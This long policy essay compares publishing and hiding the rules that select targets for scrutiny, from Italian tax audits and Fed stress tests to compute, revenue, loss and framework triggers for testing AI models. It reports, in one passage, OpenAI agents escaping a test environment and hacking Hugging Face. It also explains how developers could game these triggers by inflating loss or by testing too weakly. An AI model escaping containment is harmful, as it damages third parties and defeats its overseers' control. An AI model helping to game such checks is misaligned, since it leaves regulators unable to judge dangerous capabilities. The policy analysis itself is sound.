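Real firms don't all save the same amount by violating, which weakens the case for announcing targets. If savings range evenly from 0 to 20,000 and getting caught costs 100,000, a secret 5% chance of inspection makes 25 of the 100 firms comply. Naming 50 firms gives each a 10% chance, which persuades half of them, or 25 again. An announcement helps only if doubling the chance of inspection more than doubles the share of firms that comply. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that bursts of heavy surveillance can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise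 crime. In the simulation of Texas plants in an earlier section, crackdowns did more harm than spreading inspections evenly, so whether concentrating inspections helps probably varies by industry.

The calculation also assumes that firms know the true chance of inspection, but many don't. In Uruguay, the economist Marcelo Bérgolo and colleagues found that firms greatly overestimated their chance of a tax audit. If the 100 firms in the example believed that a 5% chance was 15%, secrecy would deter all of them even with the lower penalty. An agency can rely on such overestimates only until firms learn the true chance, and the Chilean fish sellers took just a few weeks to learn when inspectors came.

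### An audit line for every Italian firm

Italy tested disclosure on a much larger scale. In 1998 it introduced the Sector Studies for self-employed people and firms with revenue of up to about €5.2 million. For each line of business, the tax agency and a publicly owned analysis company used past declarations to estimate a formula that predicted a firm's revenue from its costs, staff, equipment and premises. Between February and May each year, the agency released free software called Gerico. A firm entered its figures for the previous year and saw its "presumed" revenue before it had to file. If the firm declared at least that much, the agency could not audit it on the basis of the Sector Studies, but could still audit it for other reasons.

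Di Gregorio and colleagues built a model of how firms would respond. A firm with true revenue y declares d and hides the difference, e. Its gain from hiding is

τe(1 − γp) − c(e),

where τ is the tax rate, p is the chance of an audit, γ is the penalty factor (the multiple of the evaded tax that the firm pays if an audit takes place) and c(e) is the cost of hiding, such as the trouble of keeping a second set of books. The chance of an audit is high if the firm declares less than its line and low if it declares the line or more.

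Suppose the tax rate is 0.3, the penalty factor is 2 and hiding e euros of revenue costs a firm e²/200,000. Firms that declare less than 100,000 euros face a 20% chance of an audit, and those that declare 100,000 or more face a 5% chance. If the chance of an audit is p, hiding one more euro saves 0.3 × (1 − 2p) in tax, after expected penalties, and costs e/100,000. A firm hides revenue until the two are equal, so it would hide 18,000 euros if its audit chance were 20% whatever it declared, and 27,000 if it were 5%. Because the chance changes at 100,000, how much a firm hides depends on its true revenue.

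| True revenue | Hidden if the audit risk is 20% for everyone | Hidden with the disclosed line | Declared with the disclosed line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 | 87,000 |
| 110,000 | 18,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 120,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| 150,000 | 18,000 | 27,000 | 123,000 |

The firm with 110,000 would gain 1,620 if it kept hiding 18,000, but it gains 2,200 by declaring exactly 100,000, because the lower audit risk is worth more than the extra tax. If the firm with 105,000 declared enough to reach the 100,000 line, it would have too little hidden to make the change worthwhile. The firm with 150,000 was already declaring more than 100,000, so the line lowers its audit risk and it hides 50% more than before.

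Whether the line raises more tax overall depends on how many firms earn far more than it. If true revenues are spread evenly between 100,000 and 120,000, the average amount hidden falls from 18,000 to about 15,000. If the range extends to 150,000, the average rises to about 21,700. A single line for every business in the country would leave many firms far above it. Gerico set each firm's line near what similar firms usually earn, so fewer firms could hide a lot of revenue and still clear it.

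### What the Italian files show

Di Gregorio and colleagues analysed more than 26 million Sector Study files, from over 4.7 million taxpayers, for the years 2007 to 2016. The files for 2007 to 2010 show a spike at firms' presumed revenue. In the band from presumed revenue to one percentage point above it, the excess of files over the number predicted by a smooth curve was 9.56 times the predicted number.

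Firms mostly changed what they reported and changed little about what they sold. Gerico came out after the year had ended, so firms could hardly have matched their sales so precisely to its figure. The agency also updated each formula at least every three years, and bunching didn't grow in the years after an update, as it would have if firms had gradually learned to adjust their production. Bunching was stronger in provinces where other records indicated more tax evasion. It was also stronger in sectors that sell mainly to consumers, whereas in Spain those sectors bunched less. A Spanish restaurant had little to fear from better auditors, so it had little reason to bunch. An Italian restaurant with a lot of unrecorded cash could declare almost any figure, and it chose the one Gerico showed.

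From 2011 the government widened the difference in audit risk through a "reward regime", which it extended to more groups of sectors each year. Firms that declared at least their presumed revenue and passed some checks on their accounts gained protection from other kinds of audit, and the agency had one year less to audit them. The government also told the agency to focus more on firms that declared less than their presumed revenue. The researchers compared sectors that had joined the regime with sectors that had yet to join, using firms that filed every year for a decade.

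Firms that had been below the line moved towards it by declaring more, relative to their presumed revenue, and those that had been above it did so by declaring less. The increases outweighed the decreases, so over six years reported revenue was about 12% higher on average in the sectors that had joined. Reported profits were 16.2% higher, which added up to roughly €33,700 of extra taxable profit for the average business. Reported costs also rose, by about 2% in the first year and 21% in the sixth, so some firms may have invented expenses to offset the extra revenue they declared.

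The 16.2% is the effect of widening the gap in audit risk between firms below and above the line, not of publishing the rule, which had been public for over a decade before the reform. To compare disclosure with secrecy, Di Gregorio and colleagues rely on their model, in which each further widening of the gap adds less revenue than the last. If a later widening raised revenue, the first one, from no gap at all, must have raised it too. This holds if audits are rare, if the cut in risk above the line is large enough compared with the increase below it, and if not too many firms have true revenues just short of the level at which they would start to respond. When true revenues follow a bell curve centred on the line, the last condition means that firms must hide less than one standard deviation of revenue. These assumptions are reasonable for small Italian firms, but nobody has tested them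 directly.

The comparison also covers only one kind of secrecy, in which firms believe that their chance of an audit is the same whatever they declare. People who file under a secret score such as the IRS's DIF formula probably suspect that odd-looking returns attract audits, and this may already restrain them. The model also leaves out the money that audits bring in. That money matters little when audits are few, but raising it is the main purpose of a good score. The Italian evidence therefore supports disclosing a line rather than auditing small firms at random, but it is much weaker evidence that the IRS should publish DIF.

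The economist Alessandro Santoro had been studying the Sector Studies since at least 2008. In a paper with Carlo Fiorio, he studied how taxpayers behave when they know the audit rule, and in another, from 2017, whether small businesses respond when the rule changes. Di Gregorio and colleagues say they are the first to ask whether disclosure itself can increase the income that firms declare.

### Why this line raised reports

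Spain's threshold led firms to report less revenue, while Italy's led many to report more, mainly because the two systems rewarded opposite behavior. A Spanish firm that declared less revenue escaped the better auditors and also saved tax. An Italian firm had to declare more revenue, and pay tax on it, to lower its audit risk. Even an Italian firm that kept hiding some revenue, and declared its target only to keep auditors away, could end up paying more tax than before.

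The individual targets helped too. Under Reinganum and Wilde's cut-off, people who earn far more than the cut-off can safely underpay. A good prediction for each firm leaves fewer people in that position, while a poor one leaves more and also puts honest firms below their targets. Suppose a shop earned 98,000 and its target is 100,000. Declaring an extra 2,000 of income it never earned would cost it 600 in tax and cut its audit risk by 15 percentage points. That would be worthwhile if an audit, even one that found nothing, would cost the owner more than 4,000 in accountant's fees and lost time. Reinganum and Wilde's model can't capture this unfairness because it assumes that an audit costs an honest firm nothing.

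A firm could also try to lower its target, the presumed revenue that Gerico calculated from the firm's details about its staff and premises. The software was free, so an owner could enter one fewer employee and see how the figure changed. The accounting checks in the reward regime would have made it harder to lower the target this way, because a firm with implausible figures lost its extra protection.

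Several other countries disclose something similar. Australia publishes benchmarks for each industry, Greece has published target profit margins, and Mexico introduced effective tax rates by sector in 2021. Italy replaced the Sector Studies from tax year 2018 with an index that rates each firm's reliability from 1 to 10. High scorers get lighter treatment, so small businesses can still see how to make an audit less likely.

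### The case for secrecy

American law takes the opposite approach. The 1981 change to the tax code that protects DIF overrides any other disclosure law and lets the Treasury judge when publication would do too much harm. The Freedom of Information Act has a broader exemption for law-enforcement guidelines whose release could help people circumvent the law.

These protections make the most sense where avoiding scrutiny is easy. If the IRS published its weights, a cheat could move a false expense from a line with a large weight to one with a small weight. This would lower the score without changing the tax bill, and DIF would get worse at separating honest returns from dishonest ones.

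Bank regulators face the same problem with stress tests. Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, projects how much large banks would lose in an imaginary recession, and uses the results to set how much capital each must hold to absorb losses. (Banks with less than $250 billion in assets generally take the test every other year.) A bank can't avoid the test by looking safe, but if it knows the Fed's models, it can arrange its business to do well in them.

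The Fed used to cite the danger of banks holding the same assets as a reason not to publish its models in full. Suppose the models assume that hotel loans lose 8% of their value in a recession and office loans 12%, when both would really lose 12%. A bank that knew this could shift $10 billion from office loans to hotel loans and cut its projected losses by $400 million without becoming any safer. If other banks did the same, they would all be in trouble when hotels failed.

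Secrecy can also discourage lending that would benefit the economy. A bank may avoid loans to small manufacturers, for example, if it doesn't know how harshly the Fed's stress test will treat them. Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyse this trade-off between gaming and excessive caution. The regulator can keep its models secret and make the test easier, so that banks no longer hold back for fear of failing. But Leitner and Williams find that revealing something about the models may still be better, for example when banks have a strong appetite for risk or when a shortage of capital does little damage.

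For years the Fed took an intermediate position. According to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), it provided only a broad description of its models until 2018. In 2019 it began releasing some equations and key variables and showing how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still kept part of the models secret.

### The case against secrecy

When a targeting rule is secret, the people it affects can't challenge it. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to link tax, benefits, housing and other records and flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. The government refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI as a breach of the right to private life, largely because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked.

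Mistakes also last longer when targeting methods are secret. Taxpayers could not see that some IRS risk scores were decades out of date. GAO, which had access to the system, found the problem. The programming error that kept the Upper Big Branch mine from receiving a warning became known only after the explosion. MSHA later put a tool online that lets anyone check a mine's record against its screening criteria, so an operator, a miner or a journalist can now spot such an omission.

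In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec makes a similar complaint about banking. Regulators keep the details of their models secret, so outsiders can't check how accurate the forecasts are. Kupiec uses data from the 2008 financial crisis to argue that inaccurate models could misdirect a lot of lending.

Publishing a model doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. From 2001, the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac ran a stress test whose equations and coefficients were published in a federal regulation. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found that the regulator never re-estimated the model, and that it badly underpredicted mortgage defaults before the government rescued both companies in 2008. Writing a model into a regulation can make it slow to change, and outsiders who find a flaw may prefer to profit from it rather than report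 it.

Secrecy also usually favors large firms. A large firm can learn about a rule by hiring a former agency employee, as some of Madagascar's brokers did, while a small one has to guess. Publishing the rule removes this advantage, although the large firm will still be better at using it.

Some rules can't be secret. A chemical plant has to know how much chlorine obliges it to write a safety report, because the authorities can't reasonably punish it for not writing one if nobody told it the threshold. This argument from legal certainty is very strong for duties but weaker for inspections, since a firm has to obey the law whether or not an inspector is coming and can't plausibly claim a right to know when it could break the law without being caught.

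Stress tests fall between the two, because they determine both how much capital a bank must hold and how closely supervisors watch it. The banking industry sued the Fed over this in December 2024. A party to the lawsuit, quoted in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, said that the test had violated administrative law and due process, and that flaws in the models had made credit scarcer and more expensive.

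### The Federal Reserve opens its models

The Fed gave way: it announced its own plan to revise the test in the month of the lawsuit, and the two sides agreed to pause the case the following May. According to *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*, the Fed agreed to disclose its models fully. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposes publishing complete documentation every year and inviting comments on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. The Fed would answer substantive comments before making such a change. The first set of documents covers 21 component models and gives their equations, variables, coefficients and known limitations, as well as the alternatives staff considered.

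The Fed gave several reasons for publishing its stress test models. It expected public scrutiny to increase confidence that the test is fair, and outside experts to suggest improvements. It also said that banks could plan better if they knew how a new line of business would affect their capital requirement, and that investors could judge each bank's risks more accurately. GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reported at the time that critics feared gamesmanship.

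On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized the changes by a vote of 6 to 1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules are largely the same as the proposal (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn). From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's two most recent results. It expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without much effect on their overall level. The dissenter, Michael Barr, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, called the test increasingly hollow and argued that the Fed should stop using it to set capital requirements and instead use stress tests flexibly to look for weaknesses.

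It is too early to tell who is right about gaming. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) explains that the 2026 test mostly used the previous year's models while staff reviewed comments, and banks need time to change what they hold. The answer will depend partly on whether banks shift towards the assets that the models treat most leniently and, if they do, how quickly the Fed corrects the models, since it now has to publish material changes and take comments before using them.

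The Fed has kept some of its testing unpredictable. It also tests banks with large trading operations against an imaginary market crash, applied to whatever they held on a particular date. The date changes every year within a window set by regulation, and the 2025 proposal widened that window. The Fed's reason is that real crashes come without warning, but an uncertain date should also make it harder for a bank to look safe for one day, as American counties did on the EPA's monitoring days. Under the final rules, these banks will face two such crashes a year, and the larger loss will count.

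### Publishing the rule but not the draw

Lazear's example contains a compromise of this kind. The agency gains by naming the 50 firms and publishing their odds of a visit, but also by keeping secret which five it will visit. If it named the five, only they would have a reason to comply.

OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme worked in much the same way. OSHA publicly described how it used injury rates to build its inspection lists, but it didn't disclose the cut-offs or the names drawn. An employer could know that a high injury rate made an inspection more likely, but couldn't work out that it was safe from inspection that year.

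An agency that follows this approach would always publish the duties, for legal certainty. Whether to publish a selection criterion depends on the easiest way for a firm to stop meeting it. To avoid selection, Italian firms had to declare more revenue and Australian importers have to send clean consignments, so those governments lose little by explaining their rules. A criterion that firms can escape by moving figures between lines of a form is much riskier to publish. Even then, the agency can disclose what kinds of information it uses and give trusted outsiders access to the rest. In 2023, researchers from Stanford, the US Treasury and elsewhere used confidential tax records to show that the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.7 times as often as other taxpayers. Their work did not reveal how to get a lower DIF score.

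The draw should be unpredictable, but it can be held in public. From 2003, Brazil's federal government chose municipalities for anti-corruption audits by public lottery, so mayors couldn't know the result in advance. The economists Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan estimated that an audit reduced later corruption in the same municipality by 8%.

Unpredictable inspections cost more because inspectors have to be ready to go anywhere, but in Chile the results easily justified the extra cost. A public draw also protects against insiders, provided outsiders can check that it includes every case. In Madagascar, some declarations were left out.

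## The triggers that select AI models for intensive testing, and how exposed they are

The Federal Reserve made its stress-test models public only after a lawsuit, but the rules that select AI models for close testing have nearly all been public from the start. Some are legal thresholds based on the computing used to train a model and on the developer's revenue. OpenAI has proposed another, based on how well a model predicts text. The rest are conditions that developers write into their own safety policies. In almost every case, the developer supplies the number used to decide whether a model gets close testing.

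The tests are expensive. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. Testers then measure how much the model improves the novices' success rate.

### Duties to test and duties to publish

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to test, and it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in June 2025 the research group Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ operations, from 12 developers.

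The developer must then evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer runs these tests itself, although the Commission can also evaluate the model.

Exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest. A developer that stays under 10²⁵ floating-point operations avoids the automatic duty, but the Commission can still designate its model on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of users.

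American state laws mostly require developers to publish information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main duties apply to developers of such models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

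SB 53 doesn't prescribe any particular test. But each developer's framework has to explain how the developer finds out whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and a developer that doesn't follow its own framework breaks the law. In effect, California enforces whatever trigger the developer chose. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own practices while giving government the means to check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

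New York has adopted California's two thresholds, and Illinois has passed a similar law. Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit every year, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but the audit requirement does not make developers run any particular test.

| Law | What brings a model or developer within it | Duty to test the model | Other main duties |
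|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Yes | Notify the Commission, report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties also need revenue above $500 million | Only what the developer's framework promises | Publish a framework and model reports, report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same two thresholds | Only what the framework promises | Register, publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
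| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Only what the framework promises | As in California, plus yearly audits from 2028 |

### What a count of operations includes

A developer can estimate its training compute before training starts. For the usual kind of language model, the standard approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that are active for each piece of text, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold and well below California's. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success, adds more operations afterwards.

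Rijo says legislators favour compute because it is easy to count and hard to fake. That seems right, since a developer that lied about its compute would have to account for the electricity, the chips and the staff who ran them. But a developer can stay below a compute threshold without lying, by building the model in a way that needs less compute, just as the Spanish firms in an earlier section could have got below their threshold by selling less.

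Some ways of making a model more capable add little or nothing to the count. A model can spend longer working on each question after its release, which uses compute but isn't training. A developer can also train a small model on a stronger model's answers, so that the small one picks up some of the stronger one's abilities with little compute. The Commission's guidelines deal with part of this by counting the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data. Developers use both methods for ordinary commercial reasons, and would do so even if no law mentioned compute.

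### Claude models below the Californian line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing used to train Claude, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models could still exceed 10²⁶, because the company said only "most".

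Anthropic is still a large frontier developer under California's SB 53 even if some of its models fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model. But the law's reports on new models and incidents concern only frontier models, so a company can be subject to SB 53 without having to file these reports for most of the models it releases.

McCandlish said the 10²⁶ compute line had already caused one serious incident to fall outside regulation. In 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Lowering the compute line might not have changed that, because SB 53 also defines critical incidents narrowly, mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic harm. Constantin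 (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, afterwards asked California to strengthen it.

The disclosure is not evidence of gaming. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress in capabilities to better algorithms, which save money whether or not there is a law. Suppose a model with certain abilities takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train this year, and efficiency triples annually. The same abilities will take 10²⁶ operations next year and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ the year after. The developer will have gone from three times the Californian threshold to a third of it, even if it never considered the law. Showing gaming would require evidence that the developer chose its methods to avoid the law, such as internal messages or a training run that stopped just short of the threshold for no technical reason.

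The motive may not matter much to the public, since a capable model escapes the duties either way. But it affects the remedy, because a regulator can punish evasion, while punishing efficiency would be absurd. If efficiency is the cause, the regulator has to change the threshold instead.

Anthropic wants the compute threshold lowered. It described 10²⁶ operations as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That counts against the idea that Anthropic was staying below the old threshold to avoid scrutiny.

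Efficiency gains would offset a tenfold cut in the threshold in about two years if efficiency triples every year (log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1), or in about 15 months if it improves sixfold a year.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold would catch the wrong companies. In October, he wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic and circulating in Congress would regulate models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models and eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November, he added that 10²⁵ is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models, and that rich laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

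Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened the first point. If models that advance the frontier can use less than 10²⁶ operations, 10²⁵ isn't a hundred times below the frontier, at least at Anthropic. The point about cost is stronger, because writing a framework and running expert tests costs about the same for a company of 50 people as for one of 5,000, and more small companies will cross any fixed line as hardware gets cheaper. Exempting companies below a certain revenue would address much of that objection, and Anthropic's recommendation covers only large developers.

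### Revenue

The $500 million revenue test is meant to spare small companies. It measures the developer and gives a regulator no information about the model. The revenue figure comes from the developer's accounts, which auditors and tax authorities also see, so it is probably the hardest of these numbers to misreport.

AI developers seem unlikely to hold their revenue just below California's $500 million threshold. A developer with sales of $510 million would have to give up $10 million in sales to avoid publishing some documents and reporting incidents. Splitting the company wouldn't help much either, because California counts affiliates' revenue together.

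A developer can fall outside the revenue test without trying to. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product to sell can train a frontier model while its revenue is close to zero. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company whose sales surge in January can have almost twelve months before the heavier duties apply. In California such a developer still has to publish a basic report on a frontier model and report critical incidents, but it doesn't need a framework, so the state has no promise of testing to enforce.

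### Pretraining loss

Since efficiency is what undermines a compute threshold, one could measure what the computing achieves instead. Training a language model usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ,

where n is the number of tokens in the test text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, so on average it is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

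*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a November 2026 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. The essay gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and links a loss of about 0.76 to groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 (summarised in overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross certain limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They would also agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them.

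This limit is stricter than a trigger for tests because a developer that reached it would have to stop. Regulators could also use the same number to select models for intensive testing, but no law yet uses it for either purpose.

The proposal is partly a response to how fast pretraining loss is now falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the independent evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted trends to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the faster rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months.

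A loss trigger has an advantage over a compute trigger. If a developer finds a way to get the same predictions from a tenth of the computing, the model's compute drops below the threshold but its loss doesn't change. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers loss to compute for roughly this reason, but doubts that loss is exactly the right measure.

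The developer chooses the text, measures the loss and reports it. OpenAI used code from its own codebase, which no outsider has. Developers also cut text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 100 on the same passage, but one developer's software cuts it into 125 tokens and the other's into 145. The first model's average is 0.80, while the second's is 0.69 and appears to have reached Pachocki's next window. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit.

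That problem is easy to fix by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens and having everyone use the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could create a shared test fairly easily. The third party would have to keep the text secret, since a model trained on it would predict it unusually well.

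### What loss leaves out

Anthropic's chief science officer replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't capture what models learn after pretraining, it is easy to game, and limiting it would push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

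Faisal (2026) gives Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
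| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. They differ mostly in reinforcement learning, which taught o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them but scored 12 points below o3. A threshold at 0.89 would therefore have selected GPT-4.5 for intensive testing but not the more capable o3. The pattern is similar but smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

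Kaplan interprets loss as a rough lower bound on what a model can do. A low loss is therefore a decent reason to test a model, but there is little justification for skipping a model because its loss is high. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together despite almost three years of progress between them.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a loss limit would miss. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and uses a linear formula to predict a model's capability score from its release date and its loss, adjusted for differences in tokens. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress (95% confidence interval 35% to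 75%) would have continued at a fixed loss.

A limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models, which Ivanov isn't sure it does. The estimate also comes from a period when nobody was limiting loss. Under a limit, developers would presumably put more money into other sources of progress, whose share could then rise.

A testing trigger based on a fixed loss threshold goes out of date, though more slowly than one based on compute. At 6.9 points a year, models just outside the threshold would be about 14 points more capable after two years. That is nearly the gap between GPT-4o and o1 in Kaplan's table, though the two scales aren't exactly the same.

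Kaplan's third drawback is the most worrying. A developer that can't lower its loss any further might build a smaller pretrained model and rely on heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe. Hiding some sales left a Spanish firm much as it was, but a developer that changes its training to satisfy a limit could end up with a more dangerous model than it would otherwise have built.

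The pressure to avoid a trigger depends on its consequences. A developer facing a ban on further pretraining has a strong reason to look for a way around it, but rebuilding the whole training process to avoid a few weeks of testing would rarely be worth the trouble. Much of the argument against using loss as a trigger is therefore an argument against using it as a hard limit.

### Making a model look worse

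Developers can also game loss directly. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to every token that contains one, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Any auditor would notice that, but Larsen and colleagues expect that subtler versions exist. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, thinks it is surely easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely hurting the abilities its developer cares about.

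Gaming a loss threshold is easier than most of the gaming in earlier sections, because the developer needs only a worse score on a test that no customer looks at. Davidmanheim accepts that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial, but still thinks loss is harder to game than most other measures.

Larsen and colleagues would have technical auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities that the developer had hidden. Cases are harder when nobody can tell whether the developer is gaming the trigger. A developer may have good reasons to start training its models to predict several tokens at once, or to change how it splits text into tokens, but these changes can also make its loss look worse.

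They nevertheless support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party applies it. They expect people to notice crude gaming and improve the rule. They worry more that developers who stopped at a limit would keep discovering better algorithms, and could then advance suddenly if the limit ended or someone stole the discoveries. That objection applies to a limit on training but hardly at all to a trigger for tests.

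### Triggers that developers write for themselves

The remaining triggers are in the safety frameworks that developers publish. California now requires large developers to follow theirs. In a typical framework, according to the Frontier Model Forum, the developer specifies dangerous capabilities in advance and states how and when it will test for them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as updated in April 2025, sets out two stages of testing for every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and for some agents that it uses only internally. The first stage consists of automated tests, each with a threshold score indicating that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Reaching the threshold can lead to the second stage, which OpenAI calls a deep dive and which may include expert red-teaming or a laboratory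 study with human participants.

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Later versions dropped those numbers. Version 3, from September 2025, relies on "early warning" evaluations of the most powerful models, with an alert threshold set low enough for a model to cross it before reaching a critical level. Rijo gives 3.1 as the version in force in October 2026.

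Anthropic used a similar rule in early 2025. A model got a full assessment if its effective compute was at least four times that of the last model assessed, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and related methods had accumulated. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, dropping its unilateral commitment to pause, and has since published periodic reports on the risks from its models. Setting a due date for a report, rather than tying it to a measurement, prevents the developer from postponing it by changing what gets measured.

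Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, the company said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside check on the same question. METR saw internal data, but the public can't retrace its reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

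All these triggers are more closely related to danger than compute or loss are. But they are more exposed to gaming in one respect, because the developer designs the screening test, runs it and interprets the result. A model's score depends a good deal on how hard the testers try. A capable model can look harmless if it is tested with a short time limit, few tools and no attempt to find the best instructions. This can happen without cheating, because a team under pressure to release a model may stop testing sooner.

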